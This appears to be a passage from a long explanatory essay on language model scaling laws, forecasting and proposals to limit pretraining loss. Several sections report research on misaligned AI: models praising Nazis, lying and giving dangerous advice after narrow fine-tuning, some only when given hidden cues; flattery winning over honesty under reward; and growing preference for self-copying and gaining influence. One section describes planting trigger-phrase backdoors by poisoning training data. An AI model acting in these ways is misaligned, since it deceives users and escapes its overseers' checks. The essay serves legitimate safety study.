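Larger models do worse than smaller ones on some tasks, which researchers call inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest, collected such tasks. In one, called hindsight neglect, larger models judged a bet by its result instead of its odds.

The downward trend on that task ended with GPT-4, which OpenAI found did much better than earlier models. Other researchers had already seen scores on some tasks fall and then recover as models grew. A forecaster who extended the downward trend in 2022 would have got the direction wrong, and so would one who extended a rising curve just before it turned down.

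The turn came from models learning something new, presumably how to infer the intended rule, and nothing in the earlier scores indicated when this would happen. For forecasting, this matters more than the particular failures of those older models, which are now mostly of historical interest.

### Why recent studies disagree

Lourie, Hu and Cho re-examined 46 tasks from the study by Gadre and colleagues to find out how common irregular curves are. Scores on only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the others, scores fell, changed direction, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or were too noisy to extrapolate.

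The trend could also depend on details of the experiment. Two groups trained models on the same web text, but as the loss improved, scores on CommonsenseQA rose and fell in one group's results and followed a clean curve in the other's. The groups had used different architectures, question formats and numbers of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one set of experiments because the models' losses were too similar, but a trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

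Even the text used to measure the loss could change which training data appeared better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, by their scores on CoQA, a test of conversational question answering. At equal loss on C4, the models trained on RedPajama scored better. When the loss was measured on computer code instead, the order reversed.

A few months later, researchers at Apple reached a much more optimistic conclusion. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped the loss and predicted accuracy directly from compute. For models with 20 training tokens per parameter, they used

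−ln Q = A/C^α,

where Q is the accuracy after adjusting for guessing. This is the same form as in the ten-token example and in OpenAI's prediction for HumanEval. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the two constants on the smaller runs, and predicted the scores of the larger ones on twelve benchmarks. The average error was 2.0 points. It ranged from 0.5 points for simple science questions to 5.6 for school mathematics problems.

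In a separate comparison on Krajewski and colleagues' data, the two-step methods had average errors of 4.4 and 4.7 points, against 1.5 for the direct formula. The researchers think that errors in the predicted loss grow when the second step converts loss into accuracy. Bhagia and colleagues, however, had earlier found that two steps worked better than one for MMLU and HellaSwag. A broken power law with one break, which lets the curve bend, was more accurate than the simple formula on six of the twelve benchmarks and less accurate on the other six.

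Part of the disagreement is about how far ahead the studies looked and which tasks they counted:

| Study | Target's compute, relative to the largest run used for fitting | Tasks and runs included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, HumanEval | About 1,000 times | Problems that every model sometimes solved | Accurate for most groups |
| Bhagia and colleagues | About 80 and 200 times | 8 tasks with steady improvement in small models | Average error of about 4 points |
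| Krajewski and colleagues | Up to 6.7 times | 12 popular benchmarks, only runs at least 5 points above chance | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Lourie, Hu and Cho | No forecast, only the shape of the curve | All 46 tasks in an earlier study | 39% regular |

Krajewski and colleagues extrapolated over a much shorter distance than Bhagia and colleagues, so their smaller errors don't show that their method is better in general. They also state that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varies by task. Below that amount, a task would probably count as noisy or trendless in the classification by Lourie, Hu and Cho. Many of the irregular curves may therefore become regular with more compute, but a forecaster who has only the early part of a curve still can't extrapolate reliably from it.

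The two studies also have different criteria for success. A curve can be too noisy to count as regular and still give a forecast within a few points of the actual score, particularly if the score doesn't change much. An error of 2 points is small enough for planning a product, but it may be too large for deciding whether a model will be able to do something dangerous at all.

In both studies, the training data mattered. When Krajewski and colleagues trained only on C4, the formula still worked for general questions, but the models scored at chance on code and mathematics. Even a carefully fitted curve could not have predicted from the C4 runs how models trained on a mixture with code would do.

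Lourie, Cho and colleagues, who include two of the three sceptics from 2025, now recommend avoiding the need to predict task scores where possible. They argue that models trained on the same data with equal loss have similar abilities, so a developer can choose between two architectures by comparing their losses. When they plotted accuracy against loss, pre-norm and post-norm models fell on the same line. Models with equal loss can still differ in particular abilities, however, and comparing losses doesn't show what the chosen design will be able to do.

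*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a neural network instead of a single formula to extend a model's accuracy curve. The network's inputs are the model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens, rather than its average loss. Over 66 tasks its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for S-shaped curves, and it also worked for families of models that were not in its training data. Some of the irregularity is therefore predictable from richer data. But the network learns from how earlier models improved, so it is hard to know when to trust its predictions about an ability that none of them had.

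### Post-trained models and agents

The forecasts so far are for models straight after pretraining, but people use models that have also had post-training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected scores for thousands of openly available post-trained models. Models with similar pretraining compute had very different scores. For each of six benchmarks, they therefore fitted an S-shaped curve to the score that only the best 2% of models exceed at each level of compute, rather than to the average score.

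They then checked whether the curve for one period held for models released in the next, about three months later. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 2%, a margin that allows up to twice as many models above the curve as intended. A flat line that ignored compute did only moderately worse over all six benchmarks, with an average error of 3.6 points against 2.2 for the curve. The test also covered only levels of compute that earlier models had already reached, so it shows that the curves are fairly stable over a few months, not that they extend to larger models.

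Difficult mathematics problems were the main exception. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate that the best score on these problems for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% for the oldest models in their data to 94% for the newest. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Models that had only been pretrained were close to the best scores on MMLU-Pro, but far below them on mathematics and on following instructions. A curve based on pretraining compute is therefore least reliable for the abilities that post-training improves most.

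Agents add a further difficulty, because their scores also depend on the software around the model. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) used a model's release date to predict its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' answers. They then converted the rating into a benchmark score with an S-shaped curve. This method does not use compute, which companies no longer publish for most of their best models. In tests on 38 older models, it had a typical error of 9.5 points for the best models of the time, compared with 11.9 points for predicting scores directly from compute. The release date probably did better because it also reflects improvements in training methods.

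In early 2025, "Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that by January 2026 agents would solve 54% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, if developers used only simple tools, and 87% with the best available set-up. For Cybench, a test of hacking skills, the forecasts were 55% and 66%. On RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, it forecast that agents would match the expert baseline around December 2026, but the 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033.

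The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differ because of the set-up around the model. When Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a few basic tools, it solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public system built on the same model solved 62.2%. The model's loss was the same in both cases, so no formula that converts loss alone into a score could have predicted both results.

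## Behaviour that the average loss leaves open

A model's loss doesn't determine its behaviour, partly because its behaviour also depends on the software around it. Other reasons apply to the model on its own, and they would remain even if developers could forecast its loss perfectly.

### Rare cases in an average

Because the loss is an average, an extra 10 nats on one token in ten million raises it by only 0.000001 nats. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, the gap in loss between Chinchilla and Gopher is 0.026 nats, which is 26,000 times as large. Under the same formula, training Chinchilla on another 50 million tokens, on top of its 1.4 trillion, would have lowered its loss by 0.000001 nats.

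A case that contributes little to the average loss because it is rare can still occur often in use. If a case occurs once in every ten million tokens, a service that generates a trillion tokens a day would encounter it 100,000 times a day.

The average loss limits how common large errors can be, but only loosely. If the refit's floor is the true entropy of the text, Chinchilla's excess loss is 0.16 nats, which allows errors of 10 nats on about one token in 60, far more often than most of the failures people worry about.

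If a behaviour appears only after a particular phrase that the test text never contains, the test loss need not change. Security researchers call such a behaviour a backdoor, and planting one through the training data is called poisoning. Earlier work assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text.

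Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Half of the models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the others on about 10 or 40. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase and normal text otherwise. The backdoor did not work with 100 documents. With 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

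Those 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one. Even if learning the backdoor lowered the loss by 10 nats on every poisoned token, the largest model's average training loss would fall by only 0.000016 nats. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models (trained them further on a smaller dataset), the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened one backdoor.

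The amount of text a model needs to reach a lower average loss is a poor guide to how much it needs to learn one unwanted behaviour. For a simple and perfectly consistent rule, a few hundred examples were enough, however much other text surrounded them. The model needed far more examples from the pharmacy archive because the archive's rare questions covered a thousand unrelated facts. However, the experiment used models that were small by current standards and behaviours that were planted on purpose. Unwanted examples that get into the data by accident are seldom so consistent, so it may take more of them to have the same effect.

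### Models that fit equally well

The forum where every wise bet happened to win is a case of underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the training source. Because the procedure selects models only by that performance, arbitrary details, such as the random starting values of the parameters, determine which of them it returns.

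Models learn other shortcuts because using them lowers the error. One skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. The marks helped predict the diagnosis in the training pictures, so a model with the lowest possible error would have used them. Retraining can distinguish the two cases. If a shortcut lowers the error, every copy of the model should learn it, but if the data leave the choice open, the copies should differ.

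D'Amour and colleagues trained many copies that differed only in their random numbers. The language models were copies of BERT, an early model that learns to fill in hidden words. They pretrained five copies and fine-tuned each one 20 times per task:

| Copies | Ordinary test | Stress test |
|---|---|---|
| 50 image classifiers | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Pixelated pictures: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
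| 100 models that work out whom a pronoun refers to | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.26 to 0.51 |
| 100 models that rate how similar two sentences are | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each job: 0.3 to 0.7 |

In "The plumber apologised to the customer because she was late", the context suggests that "she" is the plumber. A model that relies on gender statistics for jobs may choose the customer instead. Copies of a model with almost the same accuracy relied on these statistics to very different degrees, and the rank correlation between a copy's pronoun accuracy and its reliance on them was only 0.08. Results on other language stress tests were also mostly weakly correlated with each other, so a model that passes one test may well fail another.

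These copies had equal accuracy on a task, which isn't the same as equal pretraining loss. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, compared models whose pretraining loss was almost the same. They generated artificial text from a random grammar, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, 3.196 nats, and they trained models to fill in hidden tokens. Then they fitted a simple linear classifier to each model's internal activations, to see how well these revealed the grammatical structure at two places in a sentence:

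| Model | Pretraining loss | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Trained with an extra objective meant to spoil the other tasks | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of the exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The table of exact probabilities had a perfect loss but the worst scores. Among normally trained models with nearly equal loss, the larger ones did better, with accuracy on one task rising from 40.4% to 50.5%.

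Liu and colleagues attribute this to how training changes the parameters. Even a perfect model can't predict random text exactly, so each batch keeps shifting the parameters slightly after the loss has stopped falling. These shifts move the model through settings with the same loss towards flatter ones, where small changes to the parameters affect the loss less. They prove this for a simple training method under certain assumptions, and in their experiments flatter models did better on the tasks. A larger network has more possible settings, including flatter ones.

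At the lowest possible loss, two models make the same predictions on all text from the source. They can differ only on other inputs or after further training, which every commercial assistant receives. But this was artificial text, and nobody can bring a model this close to the lowest possible loss on real text. Lourie, Cho and colleagues found that ordinary models with equal loss had similar accuracy, so the differences may usually be small in practice. The deliberately spoiled model shows that this similarity comes from the usual training methods, not from equal loss alone.

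### Goals that training did not separate

A model that takes actions, such as one that plays a game, can fail in unfamiliar situations because its skills no longer work there. It can also keep its skills but pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) with CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels. The player starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the player still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

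The training levels varied a lot, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so heading for the coin and heading right had earned exactly the same reward. Any number of new levels from the same generator would also have given both strategies the same score, so an ordinary held-out test could not have shown which one the player had learned.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later paper with a similar title, reports a repeat of the experiment in which varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the player to find coins anywhere. But developers can only do this if they know what to vary, and sometimes more variation is needed. In a maze game where the target had always been in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the target over quite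 a large area before the player stopped using the corner as a guide.

In another maze, a player trained to reach a yellow line was then offered a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of cases. Nothing in the training data makes this a mistake, because the target had always been both yellow and a line.

The experimenters built these coincidences into the games. Their results show what can happen when two goals fit the training equally well, but not how often such coincidences occur in the data used to train language models.

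### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a coding request with insecure code and didn't warn the user. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues describe in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley and colleagues called this kind of generalisation emergent misalignment.

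*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) cites a study that reported misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and in 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the eight questions were chosen afterwards because their answers were interesting. The 6% is therefore the fairer estimate.

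Models in two control groups gave normal answers. One group was trained on secure code. The other was trained on the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class, so the code alone can't explain the effect. A plausible explanation is that the model learns what sort of assistant would secretly give people unsafe code, and then acts like that assistant elsewhere.

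Attempts to repeat the finding have had mixed results. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but only 2 of the 12 open models they tested, each with over 200 billion parameters, showed it with both random seeds. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four of the model families it tested, including two large open models. In Nadaf's experiments with a 14-billion-parameter model, the teaching control failed, as models trained on the code with a teaching purpose gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on the insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect very sensitive to minor properties of the data, and traced an apparently instant cure largely to the length of the training answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls it an open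 question why such narrow training has such broad effects.

The most useful follow-up for judging safety tests is the one by Dubiński and colleagues. They tried several ways of preventing emergent misalignment, such as mixing the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. The models then looked safe on the usual questions, so the researchers asked the same questions with cues that resembled the training data. For the GPT-4o models in the table, the cue was an instruction to write the answer as a piece of Python text. For the GPT-4.1 models, it was a note that the user was preparing materials for a class:

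| Fine-tuning | Misaligned answers, usual questions | Misaligned answers, with cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code in the mixture | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code in the mixture | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 helpful conversations | Near 0 | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0 | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | Near 0 | Near 0 |

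The result in the fourth row qualifies that of the original control. A stated teaching purpose didn't prevent misalignment in GPT-4.1, but largely confined it to questions that came with a similar purpose. The same test found hardly any misalignment in GPT-4o. The cues that trigger misalignment can also be innocent. After training on recipes, a fifth of them for poisonous fish dishes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

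Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment mostly rose as the loss on the narrow training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one model and one dataset, and none produced a run that was much better aligned at a similar or lower loss. For a fixed model and dataset, then, the training loss may be a decent guide to how misaligned the model has become. But someone has to measure the misalignment first to know how much of it a given loss corresponds to, because a model can also learn secure code very well and stay aligned. The loss also can't be used to identify which cues bring the behaviour out.

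Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that part of the problem is avoidable. On average, their models had learned 93% of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping training early often helped. Early stopping worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice, where the training task was closer to the harmful behaviour being tested.

### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

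One way to look behind the average is to fit a separate scaling law to each kind of test data. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compare two such laws by dividing one group's error by another's:

G = γ·C^Δ.

Here C is the training compute, γ sets the initial gap, and Δ is the reference group's exponent minus the other group's. If the reference error falls as C^−0.08 and the other as C^−0.05, then Δ is 0.03, and the ratio grows by about 7% with every tenfold increase in compute, even though both errors fall.

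Researchers trained 255 models on three datasets, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOPs. On exam questions, the gaps between subjects narrowed as compute increased. With one dataset, the loss on humanities questions was 29% higher than on science and technology questions at the smallest budget, and within 5% at the largest. The gap between American and Canadian English also narrowed, but Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind American English, by 0.3% to 0.9% per tenfold increase in compute. Varieties with more English speakers online tended to catch up faster, with a correlation of 0.82 to 0.84.

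The formula has no floor, meaning the loss that even a perfect model would have, and this makes the widening gaps harder to interpret. If the floor is higher for the Nigerian texts in the test, the ratio would rise as both losses approached their floors. The correlation with the number of speakers suggests that a shortage of training text also contributes to the gaps.

Held and colleagues applied the same method to questions about risky behaviour. With more compute, the models gave more probability to answers that favoured self-improvement, gaining influence and copying themselves. Answers that favoured scheming or resisting correction stayed about as likely or became less likely. Held and colleagues conclude that pretraining alone increases the risks connected with capability but not adversarial risks. Their results give this conclusion limited support, because the probabilities stayed between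 about 49% and 53%, so the models hardly preferred either answer, and a model's choice of answer is weak evidence of how it would act as an agent.

### Does scale fix this?

Larger models often do generalise better to unfamiliar data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss on other kinds of text fell in parallel with the loss on the training source. D'Amour and colleagues cite several studies in which larger image models trained on more data also did better on a wide range of stress tests. Their own results fit this:

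| | Smaller model | Larger model, more data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary pictures | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Correct on pixelated pictures | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Correct on objects in unusual settings | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Two copies disagree, ordinary pictures of the same kinds of object | 24.5% | 9.4% |
| Two copies disagree, unusual settings | 50.9% | 25.3% |

The larger model gained more on the difficult pictures than on the ordinary ones. Its copies also disagreed much less, partly because they all started from the same pretrained model. Disagreement fell less in unusual settings than in ordinary ones, so the ratio between the two rates rose from 2.1 to 2.7. Scale therefore reduced the underspecification without removing it, and what remained was more concentrated in the unusual settings.

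This is good evidence that scale helps a model do a task in new conditions, but the evidence about unwanted behaviour is less encouraging. In the poisoning experiments, larger models were about as easy to poison as small ones, and Schreiber and Goldstein found a positive correlation of 0.67 between a model's size and the severity of its emergent misalignment.

### Abilities and values

Some AI safety researchers expect this difference to persist. They argue that a model's abilities will generalise further than the values its developers intend, because only abilities reliably lower the loss.

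Some training tasks are badly designed, but they still reward skill, since even finding a bug in the automatic checker takes skill. They reward the intended values only where the scoring is right. If human raters prefer flattery to an honest answer, a model that seeks approval will score better than one that cares about honesty. Tests also measure skill more reliably than values, because a model has to be good at mathematics to pass a difficult mathematics exam but can pass an honesty exam by knowing which answers the examiners like.

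Mistakes of skill also tend to get corrected later. A coding agent that misremembers a command gets an error message and can try another. There is no such signal when an agent has learned to please people, and if the agent examines its own aims, it can judge them only by those same aims.

CoinRun fits the argument well, because the skill of getting past obstacles carried over to the new levels and the goal did not. But abilities fail under distribution shift too, as the image classifiers' did on pixelated pictures. Human text is full of moral judgements, so a model has to learn a great deal about human values to predict it. Developers might need few examples to connect a model's behaviour to values it already understands. Pretraining doesn't make that connection itself, because it rewards predicting a cruel character's next words as much as a kind one's.

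Emergent misalignment counts against the simplest version of the argument, which is that values generalise narrowly. A few thousand coding examples changed how models behaved on many other subjects, so traits that resemble values can generalise very widely. The effects of good examples may generalise widely too. In experiments by Dubiński and colleagues, 10,000 helpful conversations removed nearly all the misalignment on the usual questions, and most of it even when cues were present. The argument therefore gives more reason to expect values to go wrong unnoticed than to expect them to generalise narrowly.

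A direct test would measure skill and intended behaviour on the same unfamiliar tasks, in models of many sizes, and check which kind of error falls faster. Relative scaling laws could make this comparison, but it would require a better measure of behaviour than questions the models answer at close to chance.

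## Pretraining loss as a limit on AI development

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5 in a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Companies had mainly used loss to plan and track their own training runs. Pachocki proposed also using it to help decide when to stop, with developers agreeing on levels of loss that none of them would go below until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI systems.

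### Abilities at each level of loss

Pachocki describes AI development as having two steps. Pretraining gives a model latent abilities, and prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then draw them out. If this is right, new abilities come mainly from pretraining, and loss measures progress in it. Pachocki also expects loss to remain useful for longer than the benchmarks. GPT-4 had nearly solved the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and it would make little sense to run those older models on today's tests.

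These are the losses he gives, with the abilities he connects to them:

| Loss | Model | Abilities |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| About 0.76 | A recent model | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68–0.70 | Future models | Further major abilities, of an unknown kind |

The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. A loss of 0.76 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

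The mathematical results worry Pachocki because they came so suddenly. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year, and the breakthroughs began when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. He thinks the same could happen in pretraining research as early as 2027, which would lower the loss faster still. AI would also speed up work on alignment and monitoring, but he thinks probably not enough to keep up. He therefore wants a first limit and a concrete condition for going past it. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

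Pachocki says it was not clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these losses. So the table is a record of what happened, and nobody has used it to make a successful forecast. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports publishing the losses, points out on his blog thezvi that loss may fall as mathematics improves partly because everything about the models keeps improving. The case for the range of 0.68 to 0.70 is weaker still, because Pachocki extrapolates it from recent progress and names no ability that should appear there. Uncertainty about what comes next can be a good reason to slow down, but it is not a reason to stop at 0.70 rather than 0.73.

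He concedes that pretraining loss has four drawbacks as a measure. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their losses are hard to compare. Loss does not correspond to any task people care about. It does not reflect advances made after pretraining, such as chain-of-thought reasoning. Nobody knows the lowest loss achievable on this code.

### The fall in 2026

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. They plotted the losses of 13 models against release date and fitted two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, seven times as fast. The ratio could be between four and ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's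 *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The difference between these rates matters for a limit, because going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

The ratio of seven may exaggerate the change, because the years before 2026 were unusually slow. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a loss of about 0.91, and o3 came out two years later with 0.902. Averaged over the whole period from GPT-4 to the model with 0.76, the loss fell by 0.04 to 0.05 a year.

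gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, gives an explanation that fits this pattern. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, then described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After fixing its problems, OpenAI could apply the accumulated improvements together and use computing capacity that it had not been able to put to work before. gw calls this the null hypothesis, the explanation that others have to beat. OpenAI's own account is similar. Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only in small part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of the newest models.

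Others suspect that the measurement is flawed. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for this. The newer tokeniser has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to split text into fewer and longer tokens, which are harder to predict. An uncorrected change would make progress before 2026 look too small, but a change in 2024 can't explain a break in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that newer models train more heavily on code and so should improve more on a test made of code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured the losses of openly available models on code, web text and a miscellaneous collection, and found that the losses correlated strongly. This weakens Ord's objection but doesn't settle it, because OpenAI's models may have become better at predicting OpenAI's style of code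 in particular.

Anthropic has since published its own curve. METR's researchers think that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly, so a peculiarity of OpenAI's test text probably isn't the whole explanation. Delayed gains seem the most likely main cause both to insiders and to observers who repeat others' views, but gw's evidence consists of public remarks and guesses about which model is which.

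If they are right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog, but the slowdown may not come if AI-driven research is the cause.

METR found that neither its own capability index nor the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, began improving faster when the loss did. In a note of 5 December, three METR researchers hypothesised that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length, and that progress in this could have kept the indices rising while the loss was nearly flat.

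The unknown floor also makes it hard to say how large the fall really was. Suppose that the excess loss shrinks with compute as C^−0.18, which is what the refitted Chinchilla exponents imply for compute-optimal training. For several invented floors, this is how much more compute, or how large an equivalent improvement in method, each fall would take:

| Floor | From 0.90 to 0.76 | From 0.76 to 0.70 |
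|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.3 | 4.4 times | 2.2 times |
| 0.5 | 11 times | 4.4 times |
| 0.6 | 34 times | 14 times |

The exponent comes from web text, so the numbers are only illustrative, but reaching a limit of 0.70 could take one modest scale-up or several large ones. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to greatly improve ability, so later limits would have to be closer together, though nobody knows how much closer.

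### Comparing losses across companies

A common limit needs a number that means the same thing at every company, and loss per token does not. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000 bytes of code, but their tokenisers split it differently:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 300 |
| Loss per token | 0.90 nats | 0.78 nats |
| Total loss | 225 nats | 234 nats |
| Bits per byte | 0.325 | 0.338 |

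Model B has the lower loss per token, yet Model A predicts the code better. Model B only looks better because it spreads its total loss over more tokens. The remedy is to divide the total by something that doesn't depend on the tokeniser, such as the length of the text in bytes:

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes).

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested this measure when Microsoft published the loss of its model MAI-2 Base. Microsoft did not need the measure in this case, because MAI-2 Base uses OpenAI's tokeniser and OpenAI let Microsoft use its test text. The loss was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

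Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenisers, but companies would still have to measure it on the same text, since some text is more predictable than other text. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) notes that Anthropic measured its curve on its own code, so we can compare the curve's slope with OpenAI's but not its level. Mowshowitz thinks using different text is acceptable at first, because how each company's models change over time matters most. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, expect that a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set.

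### What reinforcement learning adds

Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 study of scaling laws and now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three problems with using it as a limit.

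His first objection is that reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model with almost no change in loss. His examples, which the Chinese news site IT之家 also reports, use Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

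A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher. Loss was also a poor guide to capability for Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 130, 133 and 140 despite nearly equal losses. The scores for OpenAI's models are close to those in Epoch AI's public index, which lists o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1.

The table also contains some evidence for Pachocki's view. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 received the reasoning training that o1 and o3 did, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss therefore seems to be informative when models have had similar post-training, but misleading otherwise.

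Published losses don't reflect the gains from reinforcement learning because they are for base models, before that training begins. But the loss might hardly change even if one measured it afterwards. Imagine a 1,000-token solution whose success depends on one token, where the model chooses its approach. If training raises the probability of the right choice from 10% to 90%, the model solves the problem up to nine times as often. On a text that contains the right solution, its loss falls by 2.2 nats on that token, but by only 0.002 nats when averaged over all 1,000 tokens.

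Reinforcement learning therefore needs curves of its own. Khatri and colleagues (2025) fitted them in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, with experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Their curve for the share of problems that a model solves is

R = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets the steepness. The curve is S-shaped because a score can't rise above 100%. Some changes to the training method moved the ceiling, while others mainly changed how quickly the model approached it. Khatri and colleagues could predict the later part of a 100,000 GPU-hour run from its earlier part. The scores are on new problems of the same kind as the training problems, so these curves don't provide a general measure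 that could replace loss.

This kind of training seems to have had a large effect across the industry. The best score on the Epoch index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch AI cautions that several things changed in the same few months, including the amount of compute that models use to answer. Progress did not speed up on WeirdML, a test that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task.

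### What a limit would achieve

Ivanov tried to estimate how much progress would continue if loss stopped falling. He took 19 openly available reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted their scores on the Epoch index as a linear function of release date and base-model loss, corrected for differences between tokenisers. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models. A limit on loss would then slow progress to no less than about half its original speed (95% interval 35% to 75%).

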